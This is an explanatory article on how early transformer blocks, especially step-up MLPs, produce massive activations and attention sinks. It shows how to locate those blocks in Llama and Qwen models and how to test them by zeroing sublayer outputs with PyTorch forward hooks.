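# Zeroing out early layers to find what creates later attention patterns in transformers

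## Attention sinks, large norms and the idea of removing a component

A transformer language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and a stack of blocks revises these vectors one block after another. In many pretrained models, the first token's vector has a far larger norm (magnitude) than the others after one of the early blocks. From about the same depth onwards, most attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, put much of their attention on the first token, even when it carries no useful meaning.

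Researchers suspect that a single early block sets off both the attention sinks and the large norms. The obvious test is to remove that block's contribution, run the model again and see whether they remain. This takes a few lines of code, but it is easy to read too much into the result because of how a block passes its output to later blocks.

### The residual stream

A block has two sublayers. The attention sublayer comes first and mixes information across tokens. The MLP sublayer (also known as the feed-forward network, or FFN) then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither sublayer overwrites its input. Each computes an output and adds it on. Write $x_t^{(\ell)}$ for the vector of token $t$ as it enters block $\ell$, counting both from 0, with $a$ for the attention output and $m$ for the MLP output:

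$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_t^{(\ell)} = x_t^{(0)} + \sum_{j<\ell}\left(a_t^{(j)} + m_t^{(j)}\right)$$

This running total is the residual stream. Whatever a block adds to it stays there until a later block cancels it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that middle blocks typically add values two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the huge ones already in the first token's vector, so one large early addition dominates the vector for most of the model's depth. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can remove one term without changing any earlier term, though the later terms will change because later sublayers receive a different input.

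Those sublayers do not work on the raw stream. The original transformer rescaled the vectors after each addition, an arrangement with the name post-norm. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the reverse order, pre-norm, as the current standard, because post-norm made training unstable. In a pre-norm model each sublayer receives a rescaled copy of the stream, and the stream itself runs on without rescaling and is free to grow. The usual rescaling operation is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, defined as

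$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries, or channels, in the vector and $g_i$ is a learned gain for each channel. Double every entry of $x$ and the output stays the same. So no sublayer in a pre-norm model ever receives the length of a token's vector, only its direction, and any account in which the large norm attracts attention has to explain how it does so through a step that throws the norm away.

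### Attention weights

Each attention head multiplies the rescaled vectors by three learned matrices, which yields a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ for every token. Leaving position encoding aside, the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$ is

$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{u\le t}\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_u/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}\quad\text{for } s\le t, \qquad \alpha_{ts}=0\quad\text{for } s>t$$

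with $d_h$ the length of the query and key vectors. The exponentials and the division make up the softmax, and the zeros are the causal mask, which keeps a token from drawing on anything after it. The head's output for token $t$ is the average of the values $v_s$ under these weights.

The attention weights in each row are positive and sum to one, so a head always attends to at least one token. The first token can attend only to itself, so $\alpha_{00}=1$ in every head of every block, and its vector at any depth depends only on which token it is. Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every text. In those models, the first token's vector at each depth is the same for every text.

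### Attention sinks and how to count them

The first of the two effects, the attention sink, was named in work on a memory problem. A model that processes a long text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and keeping only the recent ones saves memory. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, showed that this fails badly. When Llama 2 13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised this only to 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content. Attention maps of the smaller Llama 2 7B were consistent with this. Heads in blocks 0 and 1 attended mostly to nearby tokens, while heads in later blocks attended heavily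 to the first token.

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Xiao and colleagues traced sinks to the softmax, which forces a head to place its attention weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token can receive this weight from every later one. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) added a reason why training might favour sinks. In a head they examined in Gemma 7B, the BOS token had the smallest value vector, so attention to it changed the other tokens very little. They argue that this keeps a deep model from blending its tokens until they are hard to tell apart.

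To say whether an intervention has removed the sinks, one needs a number. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, proposed the measure now in common use, and Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, write it block by block. For head $h$ of block $\ell$, in a text of $T$ tokens, the sink score of token $k$ is the average attention it receives:

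$$S_k^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{\alpha_{0,k}^{(\ell,h)} + \alpha_{1,k}^{(\ell,h)} + \dots + \alpha_{T-1,k}^{(\ell,h)}}{T}$$

The sink rate is the share of the block's $H$ heads whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$, by convention 0.3:

$$R_k^{(\ell)} = \frac{\text{number of heads } h \text{ with } S_k^{(\ell,h)} \ge \tau}{H}$$

Averaging this over all blocks gives one figure for the whole model. Gu and colleagues measured 99% for Llama 3 8B on ordinary text and 77% for the much older GPT-2 XL. Barbero and colleagues found that about 80% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks.

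The 0.3 threshold is a convention. Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to find the best threshold, and they chose a value that was strict and did not depend much on the length of the text. They also advise fixing that length, for instance at 64 tokens, which matters because short texts raise the score. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token a score of $\frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1T\right)$, which is about 0.07 for 64 tokens but 0.34 for 8. With an 8-token prompt, a head with no preference for the first token would therefore count as a sink head. The exact threshold seems to matter less. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) found the same overall trends at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

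### Massive activations and the norm of the first token

Two papers first reported the second effect in February 2024. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied directions in the residual stream that have almost no bearing on the model's choice of next word. In Llama 2 13B, he found that the MLP sublayer of block 3 adds a vector of very large norm to the first token, almost entirely along these directions, and that this vector persists until the last few blocks. He found MLPs with a similar tendency in block 1 of the 7B model and in blocks 2 and 8 of the 70B model. Filtering these directions out of the first token alone made prediction markedly worse. That particular damage did not appear when he left the first token intact and replaced the components along these directions in all the other tokens with those from a different text.

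Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, looked at single entries of the vectors and coined the term "massive activation". They loosely define it as an entry whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude. In Llama 2 13B they found two, always in the same two channels and on the first token, with magnitudes of 1,264 and 781 against a median of 0.4. Both appear all at once in the output of the paper's layer 4, which is block 3 when counting from 0, the same block Cancedda had picked out. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or line break has massive activations as well as the first token, and some models have them on words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of".

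Two entries out of 5,120 are enough to make the whole vector long. On the figures for Llama 2 13B they alone give it a norm of about 1,490, while a vector with 0.4 in every channel has a norm of about 29. Researchers usually track the effect through this norm and compare it at each depth with the average over the other tokens:

$$\rho^{(\ell)} = \frac{\lVert x_0^{(\ell)}\rVert}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert x_t^{(\ell)}\rVert}$$

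A ratio near 1 means that the first token's norm is close to that of the other tokens. In the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined, the first token's norm jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

RMSNorm then normalizes the vector's length, but a few entries still dominate. For the same Llama 2 13B vector, ignoring the gains, the two large entries become roughly 61 and 38, while a typical one shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.02. The attention sublayer therefore receives a vector that is practically zero outside two channels. This is the most likely way a large norm leads to an attention sink, and it depends on the vector's direction. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys are much shorter than those of other tokens, but they point in much the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which makes the product $q_t\cdot k_0$ large.

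### Why the same depth does not settle the cause

The timing of the two effects suggests that they are related. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked the BOS token's norm and the sink rate across the layers of six models, from 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. The norm rose sharply at the same depth where the sinks formed. In the two Pythia models whose training history they checked, both effects also appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000. The correlation between norm and sink rate across blocks was positive but loose, at 0.58 ± 0.25.

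More data of this kind would not help much. At a given layer, the BOS token's vector is the same for every text, so we cannot compare texts with large and small BOS norms to see whether the sink disappears. The norm varies only across layers, where much else changes too.

Attention in block 5 cannot affect what block 1 did earlier in the same run, so the later sinks do not produce the early norm within a run. They can influence it over the course of training, because training adjusts the early block according to what the later heads do with its output. Two explanations remain for what happens within a run. The early block may enlarge the vector, which then attracts the attention because of its size. Or the block may have two separate effects, a long vector and a key that points in the right direction, which always occur together because the block produces both by adding a single vector.

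Massive activations and attention sinks can each occur without the other. When Gu and colleagues fed Llama 3 8B a single repeated token, every position acquired massive activations, but the first-token sink rate fell to zero because many positions were equally good targets for attention. In 2026, Sun and colleagues trained a 7B model with an extra RMSNorm on the output of each sublayer. Its largest activation was 520, compared with 3,818 in the ordinary version, but its sink rate was nearly the same (44.7% compared with 46.0%). A model trained differently may build its sinks differently, so this result does not show how the ordinary version forms them.

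Suppose the pipes in a house start knocking every morning at six, and the rooms then warm up. The boiler is *necessary* for the warmth if the rooms stay cold when it is switched off. It is *sufficient* if lighting it in a cold house, with everything else left alone, warms the rooms. If someone also has to start a pump, the boiler is not sufficient. The knocking and the warmth have a *common cause* in the boiler, so they occur together even though the knocking heats nothing. Switching off the boiler stops both, so it cannot show whether the knocking contributes to the warmth. To test that, someone has to clamp the pipes while the boiler runs and check whether the radiators still get warm.

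The early block produces both the attention sinks in later layers and the large norm. The large norm may be how the block creates the sinks, or it may be only a side effect, and observation alone can't show which.

An ablation lets an experimenter change one component of a model instead of only observing it. The experimenter runs the model as usual up to that component, replaces its output with zero, an average or some other value, and lets the rest of the run proceed. The weights and the text stay the same, so any later difference comes from the replacement. In 2024, Sun and colleagues applied this method to the massive activations in Llama 2 13B. Setting them to zero at the depth where they first appear raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, while zeroing an equal number of ordinary entries did no damage. The model evidently needs those values to predict well, but perplexity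 alone does not show whether the attention sinks depend on them.

Removing a whole sublayer's output is a less precise method. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did this for the BOS token at block 0 of Llama 3 8B, the large norm and the sinks both disappeared. This result is expected under either reading, because the deletion removed both the direction and the length of the added vector.

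## Finding which early block to test

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed an output in block 0 because the first token's vector grows there in Llama 3 8B. The block varies between models, and in Qwen3 8B it is block 6, so zeroing block 0 in that model would test something else. The first step is therefore to find the block where the vector grows, which takes only ordinary runs of the model.

### Recording norms and sublayer outputs

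At every block, save the residual stream twice, once after the attention sublayer has added its output and once after the MLP has. For each token $t$ this gives two norms:

$$\lVert x_t^{(\ell)} + a_t^{(\ell)}\rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert x_t^{(\ell+1)}\rVert$$

Save the norms of $a_t^{(\ell)}$ and $m_t^{(\ell)}$ as well, the outputs of the two sublayers on their own. The running totals show where the first token departs from the rest, and the separate outputs show which sublayer is responsible. (Pythia models compute both sublayers from the same input, so they have only one running total per block, but the separate outputs are still there to save.)

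The running total alone can mislead, because many small additions in the same direction can also make a long vector. To put a number on each contribution, take any term $y$ that the model has added to the first token so far, including the original embedding, and compute its share of the vector:

$$\text{share}(y) = \frac{y\cdot x_0^{(\ell)}}{\lVert x_0^{(\ell)}\rVert^2}$$

The shares sum to 1. If one share is close to 1, a single sublayer supplied nearly the whole vector. If two or three are sizeable, those sublayers built the vector in stages, and there is more than one block to test.

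In 2024, Sun and colleagues made a version of this record for single entries, plotting the three largest magnitudes and the median at each layer, averaged over 100 texts. In Llama 2 7B, the large entries appeared within one layer and then barely changed until layer 30 of 32. They took this as evidence against a gradual build-up.

A full stop or line break with massive activations of its own can spoil the search by inflating the average over the other tokens. In a 64-token text with one full stop as large as the first token, the norm ratio $\rho$ can't exceed 63, however large both vectors are. Comparing with the median token avoids this. Late sublayers can also spoil the search because they too produce huge outputs. In 2026, Sun and colleagues found that one or a few sublayers near the end of each model cancel the massive activations by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.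 A search for the largest sublayer output could return one of these, so it is better to look for the earliest sublayer whose output makes the first token's vector grow sharply.

If the model puts a BOS token first, one text is enough to find the growth. Without a BOS token, the first token's vector depends on the opening word, so it makes sense to try many texts with different opening words.

### Published candidates and their numbering

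Sun and colleagues (2026) did this search on Llama and Qwen models. In each model, one or two early sublayers, which they call "step-up blocks", introduced the massive activations. Before that point, the affected tokens had ordinary magnitudes. All the early step-up blocks they list for the models below are MLPs.

The name is easy to misread because a "block" in that paper is a single sublayer. The paper numbers sublayers from 1, with odd numbers for attention and even numbers for MLPs. If transformer blocks are counted from 0, an even-numbered sublayer $n$ is the MLP of transformer block $n/2-1$, and an odd-numbered sublayer $n$ is the attention sublayer of transformer block $(n-1)/2$. For example, sublayer 14 is the MLP of transformer block 6.

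Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, give layer numbers instead. They studied Qwen3-4B most closely and found that massive activations appear at layer 7, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. They don't state whether they count from 0 or 1, but their numbers for two other models match the step-up results only if they count from 1. Layer 7 in Qwen3 8B then corresponds to sublayer 14, and layer 4 in Qwen2.5 7B to sublayer 8. The emergence layer of Qwen3-4B is therefore block 6, counting from 0.

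The table puts these results on one scale. The layer numbers for the two Llama models come from Sun and colleagues (2024), who also count layers from 1. Those for the Qwen models come from Shi and colleagues.

| Model | Sublayer number, from 1 | Layer number, from 1 | Counting blocks from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 2 | MLP of block 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8 | 4 | MLP of block 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 and 10 | 4 | MLPs of blocks 3 and 4 |
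| Qwen2.5 14B | 10 | – | MLP of block 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14 | 7 | MLP of block 6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 | – | MLP of block 6 |

Mistakes of this kind are hard to notice afterwards. Qwen3 8B has 36 blocks, so code that zeroes block 14 will run without an error. The large norm and the sinks would remain, since the growth took place eight blocks earlier, and the experimenter might conclude that no single block matters. Software can also shift the index. For instance, the Hugging Face Transformers library returns a list of hidden states that starts with the token embeddings, so entry 7 is the output of block 6. It is safest to record the norms again in the code that will do the zeroing, and to check that the growth appears at the index one plans to use.

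The layer where the large norm appears seems very stable within a given model. Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B commonsense questions, mathematics problems, logic puzzles and open-ended text, with inputs of about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens, and the large norm appeared at the same layer each time. Qwen3-4B has no BOS token, so a fixed opening vector can't explain this. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the large norm appears at layer 5 in Pythia 410M regardless of the input.

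It is less certain that a single layer is responsible. Qwen2.5 7B has two step-up MLPs, and the layer number above refers only to the first. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also report more than one stage of growth in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B. In such models, zeroing one block is likely to give a partial result that reveals little about the blocks' combined effect. The MLP's design also affects whether growth is concentrated in one layer. When Sun and colleagues trained models from scratch in 2026 with a plain linear layer in place of each MLP, massive activations still formed, but they were smaller (at most 688, compared with 3,818 for the usual design) and built up over several layers.

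### Why the first token differs from the others

A block that enlarges only the first token must somehow distinguish it from the others, and the token's meaning has little to do with how. In 2026, Sun and colleagues put every vocabulary item in first position and counted how many developed massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 did, and the share was at least 98% in every model they tested. Most of the items that didn't were rare characters from scripts with little training data. In later positions, vocabulary items rarely developed massive activations.

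The causal mask is the more likely explanation. The first token can attend only to itself, so it receives a fixed linear function of its own rescaled vector, while every later token receives a mixture of values. According to the same paper, full stops and line breaks are in nearly the same situation because they attend mainly to themselves in the early blocks.

In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the effects of this in Llama 3.1 8B. They describe a two-block "P0-Sink Circuit", in which attention gives the token at position 0 a recognisable output and the MLPs then enlarge that output in a fixed direction. They also built a simple model of why an unmixed output should stand out.

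Suppose all value vectors have length 1 and lie on a cone, each at the same angle to a common axis. Let $u$ be a unit vector along the axis and $\alpha$ the cosine of the angle. Each value vector is then

$$v_i = \alpha u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;r_i$$

where the $r_i$ are independent random unit vectors at right angles to $u$. Two different value vectors share only the part along the axis, so their expected dot product is $\alpha^2$. Attention with weights $p_i$ produces the output $o=\sum_i p_i v_i$, and expanding its squared length gives

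$$\mathbb{E}\lVert o\rVert^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 + \alpha^2\sum_{i\ne j}p_i p_j$$

The weights sum to 1, so the products with $i\ne j$ sum to $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. Substituting this gives their result:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert o\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

At position 0 all the attention weight is on one token, so $\sum_i p_i^2=1$ and the expected squared norm is 1 whatever $\alpha$ is. At a position that attends evenly to ten tokens, $\sum_i p_i^2 = 10\times 0.1^2 = 0.1$ and the expected squared norm is $0.1+0.9\alpha^2$. With $\alpha=0.5$ that is 0.325, a norm of about 0.57. The norm is smaller because averaging keeps what the value vectors have in common and cancels much of the rest.

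Real outputs follow the same trend. Peng and colleagues measured the attention output of block 0 in Llama 3.1 8B without a BOS token and found an average norm of 0.87 at index 0, 0.82 at index 1, 0.66 at index 8 and 0.59 at index 64. The cone model with even attention reproduces the full drop from 0.87 to 0.59 if $\alpha$ is about 0.67. With that value, it predicts that the norm at index 1 is 85% of the norm at index 0, but the measured figure is 94%. Uneven attention would account for some of the gap, since a token that attends mostly to one position mixes less.

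I'd be wary of treating the norm as the whole signal, though.

Between index 0 and index 1 it falls by only 6% in Llama 3.1 8B and by 1% in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, from 1.04 to 1.03. Yet the token at index 1 does not normally develop massive activations, so direction must explain much of the difference. The MLP receives a rescaled copy of $x_0+a_0$, so a longer attention output affects it only by tilting that sum further towards $a_0$. Peng and colleagues found evidence that the directions differ. When they projected the vectors of Llama 3.1 8B onto two dimensions, the first tokens of different texts already formed a separate cluster before the MLP of block 1. After they subtracted the output of one attention head in block 0, the cluster was visible inside the MLP of block 0 too.

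They also cite experiments in which blocking a later token from attending to anything before it was enough to make that token a sink. This supports the causal-mask explanation more strongly than any correlation between position and norm could.

### How the MLP amplifies one direction

The difference at this stage is still modest, and the step-up MLP turns it into one of several hundredfold. Llama and Qwen models use a type of MLP called SwiGLU, which multiplies two readings of the same input. Write $h$ for the rescaled vector that enters the MLP, with RMSNorm's learned gains folded into the weight matrices so that $h$ has length $\sqrt d$. The output is

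$$m = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\right), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. For large positive $z$, $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ is almost equal to $z$. In 2026, Sun and colleagues checked this on 1,024 sentences in Llama 2 7B and found that tokens with massive activations are in this range at the step-up MLP. The SiLU then drops out, and each channel $k$ of the output is a sum of products:

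$$m_k \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\left(w_i^{\text{gate}}\cdot h\right)\left(w_i^{\text{up}}\cdot h\right) = h^\top S_k h$$

Here $w_i^{\text{gate}}$ and $w_i^{\text{up}}$ are rows of the two weight matrices, and $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that collects the weights for channel $k$. In the few channels with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ is far larger than all the others. Keeping only that one, with $s$ as its unit eigenvector and $\theta$ as the angle between $s$ and $h$, gives

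$$m_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

The paper calls this a directional quadratic amplifier. The output depends on the square of the input's alignment with $s$, so a moderate difference in alignment becomes a large difference in output. If the first token's vector had a cosine of 0.6 with $s$ and another token's had 0.05, the first token's output in that channel would be 144 times as large.

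The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all the affected channels, which explains why they become large together and why the ratio between any two is the ratio of their eigenvalues. The derivation is for Llama 2 7B, but the paper reports the same general mechanism in the other models, with differences in detail.

This gives a second way to find the block, using only the weights. For each channel $k$ of each MLP, it computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the matrix $\sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,w_i^{\text{gate}}(w_i^{\text{up}})^\top$. In Llama 2 7B, exceptionally large values occur only in the step-up and step-down MLPs. In Llama 3 8B, they stand out at channels 788, 1384 and 4062, the same channels that have massive activations when the model runs. An early MLP that stands out in both the weights and the norm record is a strong candidate.

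Shi and colleagues locate the start of the growth slightly earlier, in the RMSNorm just before the MLP, whose gains already favour the first token in Qwen3-4B. This doesn't change which block to test, because the RMSNorm and the MLP are both in block 6.

The amplifier works only on a vector that already points towards $s$. In Qwen3 8B, six complete blocks and the attention sublayer of block 6 run before the step-up MLP, and any of them may help to turn the first token's vector that way. Removing one of those earlier outputs could therefore also prevent the large norm, even though that sublayer adds nothing large. The norm record shows where the vector grows, but that is the last step, and the model may need earlier ones too.

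### What later blocks receive

RMSNorm makes these large vectors sparse and nearly identical to one another. After rescaling, but before the gains, no entry can exceed $\sqrt d$, which is 64 in a model with 4,096 channels. The massive entries have fixed proportions and the rescaling shrinks the other entries to near zero, so two tokens with different meanings end up with almost the same vector. In 2026, Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B pointed in various directions before the step-up MLP, but their cosine similarities approached 1 after it.

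Later attention heads therefore compute almost the same key for the first token, whatever word it is. According to the same paper, these keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's key space, and a head forms a sink only when its queries lie closer to them than to the keys of other tokens.

The large norm also keeps this direction stable. If a later sublayer adds a perpendicular vector 1% as long as the first token's vector, the direction turns by only about 0.6 degrees. Peng and colleagues make a related argument about training, that a small weight update changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

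For models without a BOS token, this suggests also recording the cosine similarity between the first token's vectors in different texts after each block. The similarity should rise towards 1 at the block that fixes the direction. In Llama 3.1 8B without its BOS token, Peng and colleagues found values near 1 after two blocks. With a BOS token, the measurement is useless because the vectors are identical from the start.

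### Using the order of computation

The first step, before zeroing anything, is to compare the norm record with each block's sink rate. The MLP of block $\ell$ adds its output after that block's attention weights have been computed, so the first attention it can change is in block $\ell+1$. This also holds in Pythia, where the attention and MLP sublayers run in parallel. A sink visible in a block's attention therefore cannot come from that block's MLP.

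In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues' attention maps for block 6 already show a sink on the first token, although the massive activation doesn't appear until that block's MLP. They point out that the MLP can't cause that sink, and attribute it to a direction the first token had already acquired. Zeroing block 6's MLP can therefore test only what happens to sinks from block 7 onwards. If some of those sinks remain, the earlier direction is one possible reason.

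For Llama 3.1 8B the check can be made with numbers. Peng and colleagues report sink rates averaged from a chosen block to the end of the model. With the BOS token in place, the average is 93.69% over all 32 blocks, 95.52% over the last 31 and 95.39% over the last 30. Subtraction recovers the rates of the first two blocks:

$$R_0^{(0)} = 32(0.9369)-31(0.9552)\approx 0.37$$

$$R_0^{(1)} = 31(0.9552)-30(0.9539)\approx 0.99$$

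About 37% of the heads in block 0 have a sink on the BOS token before any sublayer has added anything, so those sinks can depend only on the token embeddings and block 0's attention weights. The share rises to 99% between the attention of block 0 and the attention of block 1. Block 0 is therefore the candidate, which agrees with the result for the closely related Llama 3 8B. Without the BOS token, the same calculation shows the rise one block later, between blocks 1 and 2. An experimenter should therefore decide whether to include a BOS token before looking for the block, and keep that choice in the ablation.

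These figures seem inconsistent with the emergence layers that Shi and colleagues list for Llama 3.1 8B (layer 6 for the base model and layer 7 for the instruction-tuned version). Counted from 0, those are blocks 5 and 6, and by then nearly every head has had a sink for several blocks. An MLP at that depth may make the first token's vector longer, but it can't have started the sinks. The two papers may be using different criteria. The largest increase in the norm and its first clear departure occur at the same block when the norm jumps once, as in Qwen3, but can occur at different blocks when it grows in stages. The first departure is the right criterion for testing what starts the sinks.

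The check can only rule blocks out. If a sink first appears in block 7, its cause could be the MLP of block 6 or equally any sublayer before it.

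## Zeroing the block's output and measuring what follows

Once the norm record and the sink rates point to a block, the next step is to run the model without that block's contribution. A block adds two outputs to every token's vector, one from each sublayer, so there are several ways to remove the block, and they can give different results.

### Which outputs to remove, and at which tokens

An experimenter can leave out both $a_t^{(\ell)}$ and $m_t^{(\ell)}$, or only one of them:

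$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no block:}\quad & x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)}\\
\text{no attention:}\quad & x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + \hat m_t^{(\ell)}\\
\text{no MLP:}\quad & x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + a_t^{(\ell)}
\end{aligned}$$

The middle line has $\hat m$ instead of $m$ because the MLP normally works on the sum $x_t^{(\ell)}+a_t^{(\ell)}$. Without the attention output it receives a different input and computes a different output:

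$$m_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{MLP}\left(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_t^{(\ell)}+a_t^{(\ell)})\right), \qquad \hat m_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{MLP}\left(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_t^{(\ell)})\right)$$

This side effect matters in a step-up block, where the MLP's output depends on the square of its input's alignment with one direction. If the attention output supplies part of that alignment, zeroing that output could prevent the large norm even though the attention sublayer adds little to the norm directly. Zeroing the MLP has no such side effect within the block because nothing in the block runs after it. In Pythia models, both sublayers work on the same input, so zeroing one doesn't change the other's output in that block.

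The experimenter also has to choose the tokens. If $P$ is the set of positions that lose the MLP output, then

$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = \begin{cases} x_t^{(\ell)} + a_t^{(\ell)} & \text{if } t\in P\\[2pt] x_t^{(\ell)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $P=\{0\}$ only the first token loses it. With every position in $P$, the block has no MLP at all.

Restricting the ablation to the first token makes the result easier to interpret. In block $\ell+1$, the attention that a later token gives to the first one depends on the later token's query, the first token's key and all the other keys it can attend to. If $P=\{0\}$, every token except the first enters block $\ell+1$ with its ordinary vector, so its query and key are unchanged. If the sinks disappear in that block, the first token's changed key must be the reason. If the MLP is ablated at every token, all the queries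 and keys change, and a sink could disappear because the other tokens' queries no longer match the first token's key. From block $\ell+2$ onwards, the queries change even with $P=\{0\}$, because the other tokens received different information through attention in block $\ell+1$.

Zeroing at every position also does more damage, particularly in block 0. *What Layers When* (2025) describes language models with learned gates that let them skip computation. The gates' importance scores were high for every token in the first attention and MLP sublayers, while deeper layers were more selective. This suggests that zeroing block 0 at every position will disturb much more than the attention sinks, although gate scores are not ablation results.

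### Removing an output and erasing the stream

Zeroing the MLP's output leaves out one term of the residual stream. Zeroing the stream itself sets the whole sum to zero:

$$x_0^{(\ell+1)} = 0$$

In a Llama model, whose linear layers have no bias terms, the first token's vector would then stay at zero for the rest of the run. RMSNorm turns a zero vector into a zero vector, since a small constant under the square root prevents division by zero. The first token attends only to itself, so its attention output is zero, and the MLP also outputs zero when its input is zero.

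The attention it receives would not be zero, however. A zero key gives a score of exactly 0 with every query, and whether 0 is high or low depends on the competition. Among 20 tokens that all score 0, the erased token gets 5% of the attention. If the other 19 score $-3$, it gets

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0+19e^{-3}} \approx 0.51$$

An experimenter who erased the stream by mistake could therefore find a strong sink still in place and wrongly conclude that the block didn't create it. This mistake is easy to make in the Hugging Face Transformers library, where a Llama block returns the updated stream, not just what the block added, so replacing its output with zeros erases the stream. To skip the block, the code has to return the block's input. The MLP module returns only $m$, so zeroing its output is correct.

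### A forward hook

PyTorch, the software library that runs most open models, allows users to attach a function called a forward hook to any part of a model. The hook runs whenever that part has computed its output, and any value it returns replaces the output. In pseudocode, zeroing the MLP of block 0 at the first token looks like this:

```python
def zero_first_token(module, inputs, output):
    changed = output.clone()
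    changed[:, 0, :] = 0        # all texts, first position, all channels
    return changed

normal = run_and_record(model, texts)

handle = model.blocks[0].mlp.register_forward_hook(zero_first_token)
ablated = run_and_record(model, texts)
handle.remove()
```

`run_and_record` stands for code that saves the attention weights and the residual stream at every block. Writing `changed[:, :, :] = 0` instead would zero the MLP at every position.

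Some mistakes produce no error message. If the hook lacks its `return` line, PyTorch keeps the original output and the "ablated" run is an ordinary one. If the last line is missing, every later run in the session is ablated, including any new baseline. Index 0 must also be the first token of the text. When texts in a batch differ in length, some software pads the shorter ones on the left, so their index 0 is padding. When a model generates text using stored keys and values, each step after the first processes only the newest token, which gets index 0. A single pass over complete, unpadded texts avoids both indexing problems.

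Two comparisons will catch most errors. The first token's vector after the ablated block should equal $x_0^{(\ell)}+a_0^{(\ell)}$ from the ordinary run, apart from rounding. The attention weights in blocks 0 to $\ell$ should also match between the two runs, because the MLP of block $\ell$ runs after those weights are computed.

### The ablation in Llama 3 8B

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only the MLP's contribution to the BOS token, in the blocks where massive activations emerge. In Llama 3 8B, this meant removing the MLP output at the BOS position in block 0. The BOS token kept its embedding and its attention output from that block, and all 31 later blocks could still add to its representation.

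| Measurement | Ordinary run | Without the MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| Sink rate | 0.85 to 1.0 | 0 |
| BOS norm compared with other tokens | about 100 or 1,000 times as large | within a factor of 2 |
| Matrix entropy | falls to 0.02 | stays at 0.4 to 0.5 |

The ordinary norm ratio is $10^2$ in the paper's text but $10^3$ in its figure caption. Both are far above 2, so the conclusion does not depend on which is right.

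The sink rate depends on a threshold, so a head whose average attention to the BOS token dropped from 90% to 25% would count the same as one whose attention dropped to 1%. Reporting the average sink scores too would distinguish these cases. The rate also covers only the BOS position. Computing the score for every position would show whether the attention moved to another token, such as a full stop.

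Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the sink rate as 0 at every depth of the ablated model, which is hard to reconcile with other results. The ablation cannot change the attention in block 0, and Peng and colleagues' figures imply that about 37% of the heads in that block have a BOS sink in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The difference may come from the texts, since Peng and colleagues used texts of at most 64 tokens, and short texts raise the score.

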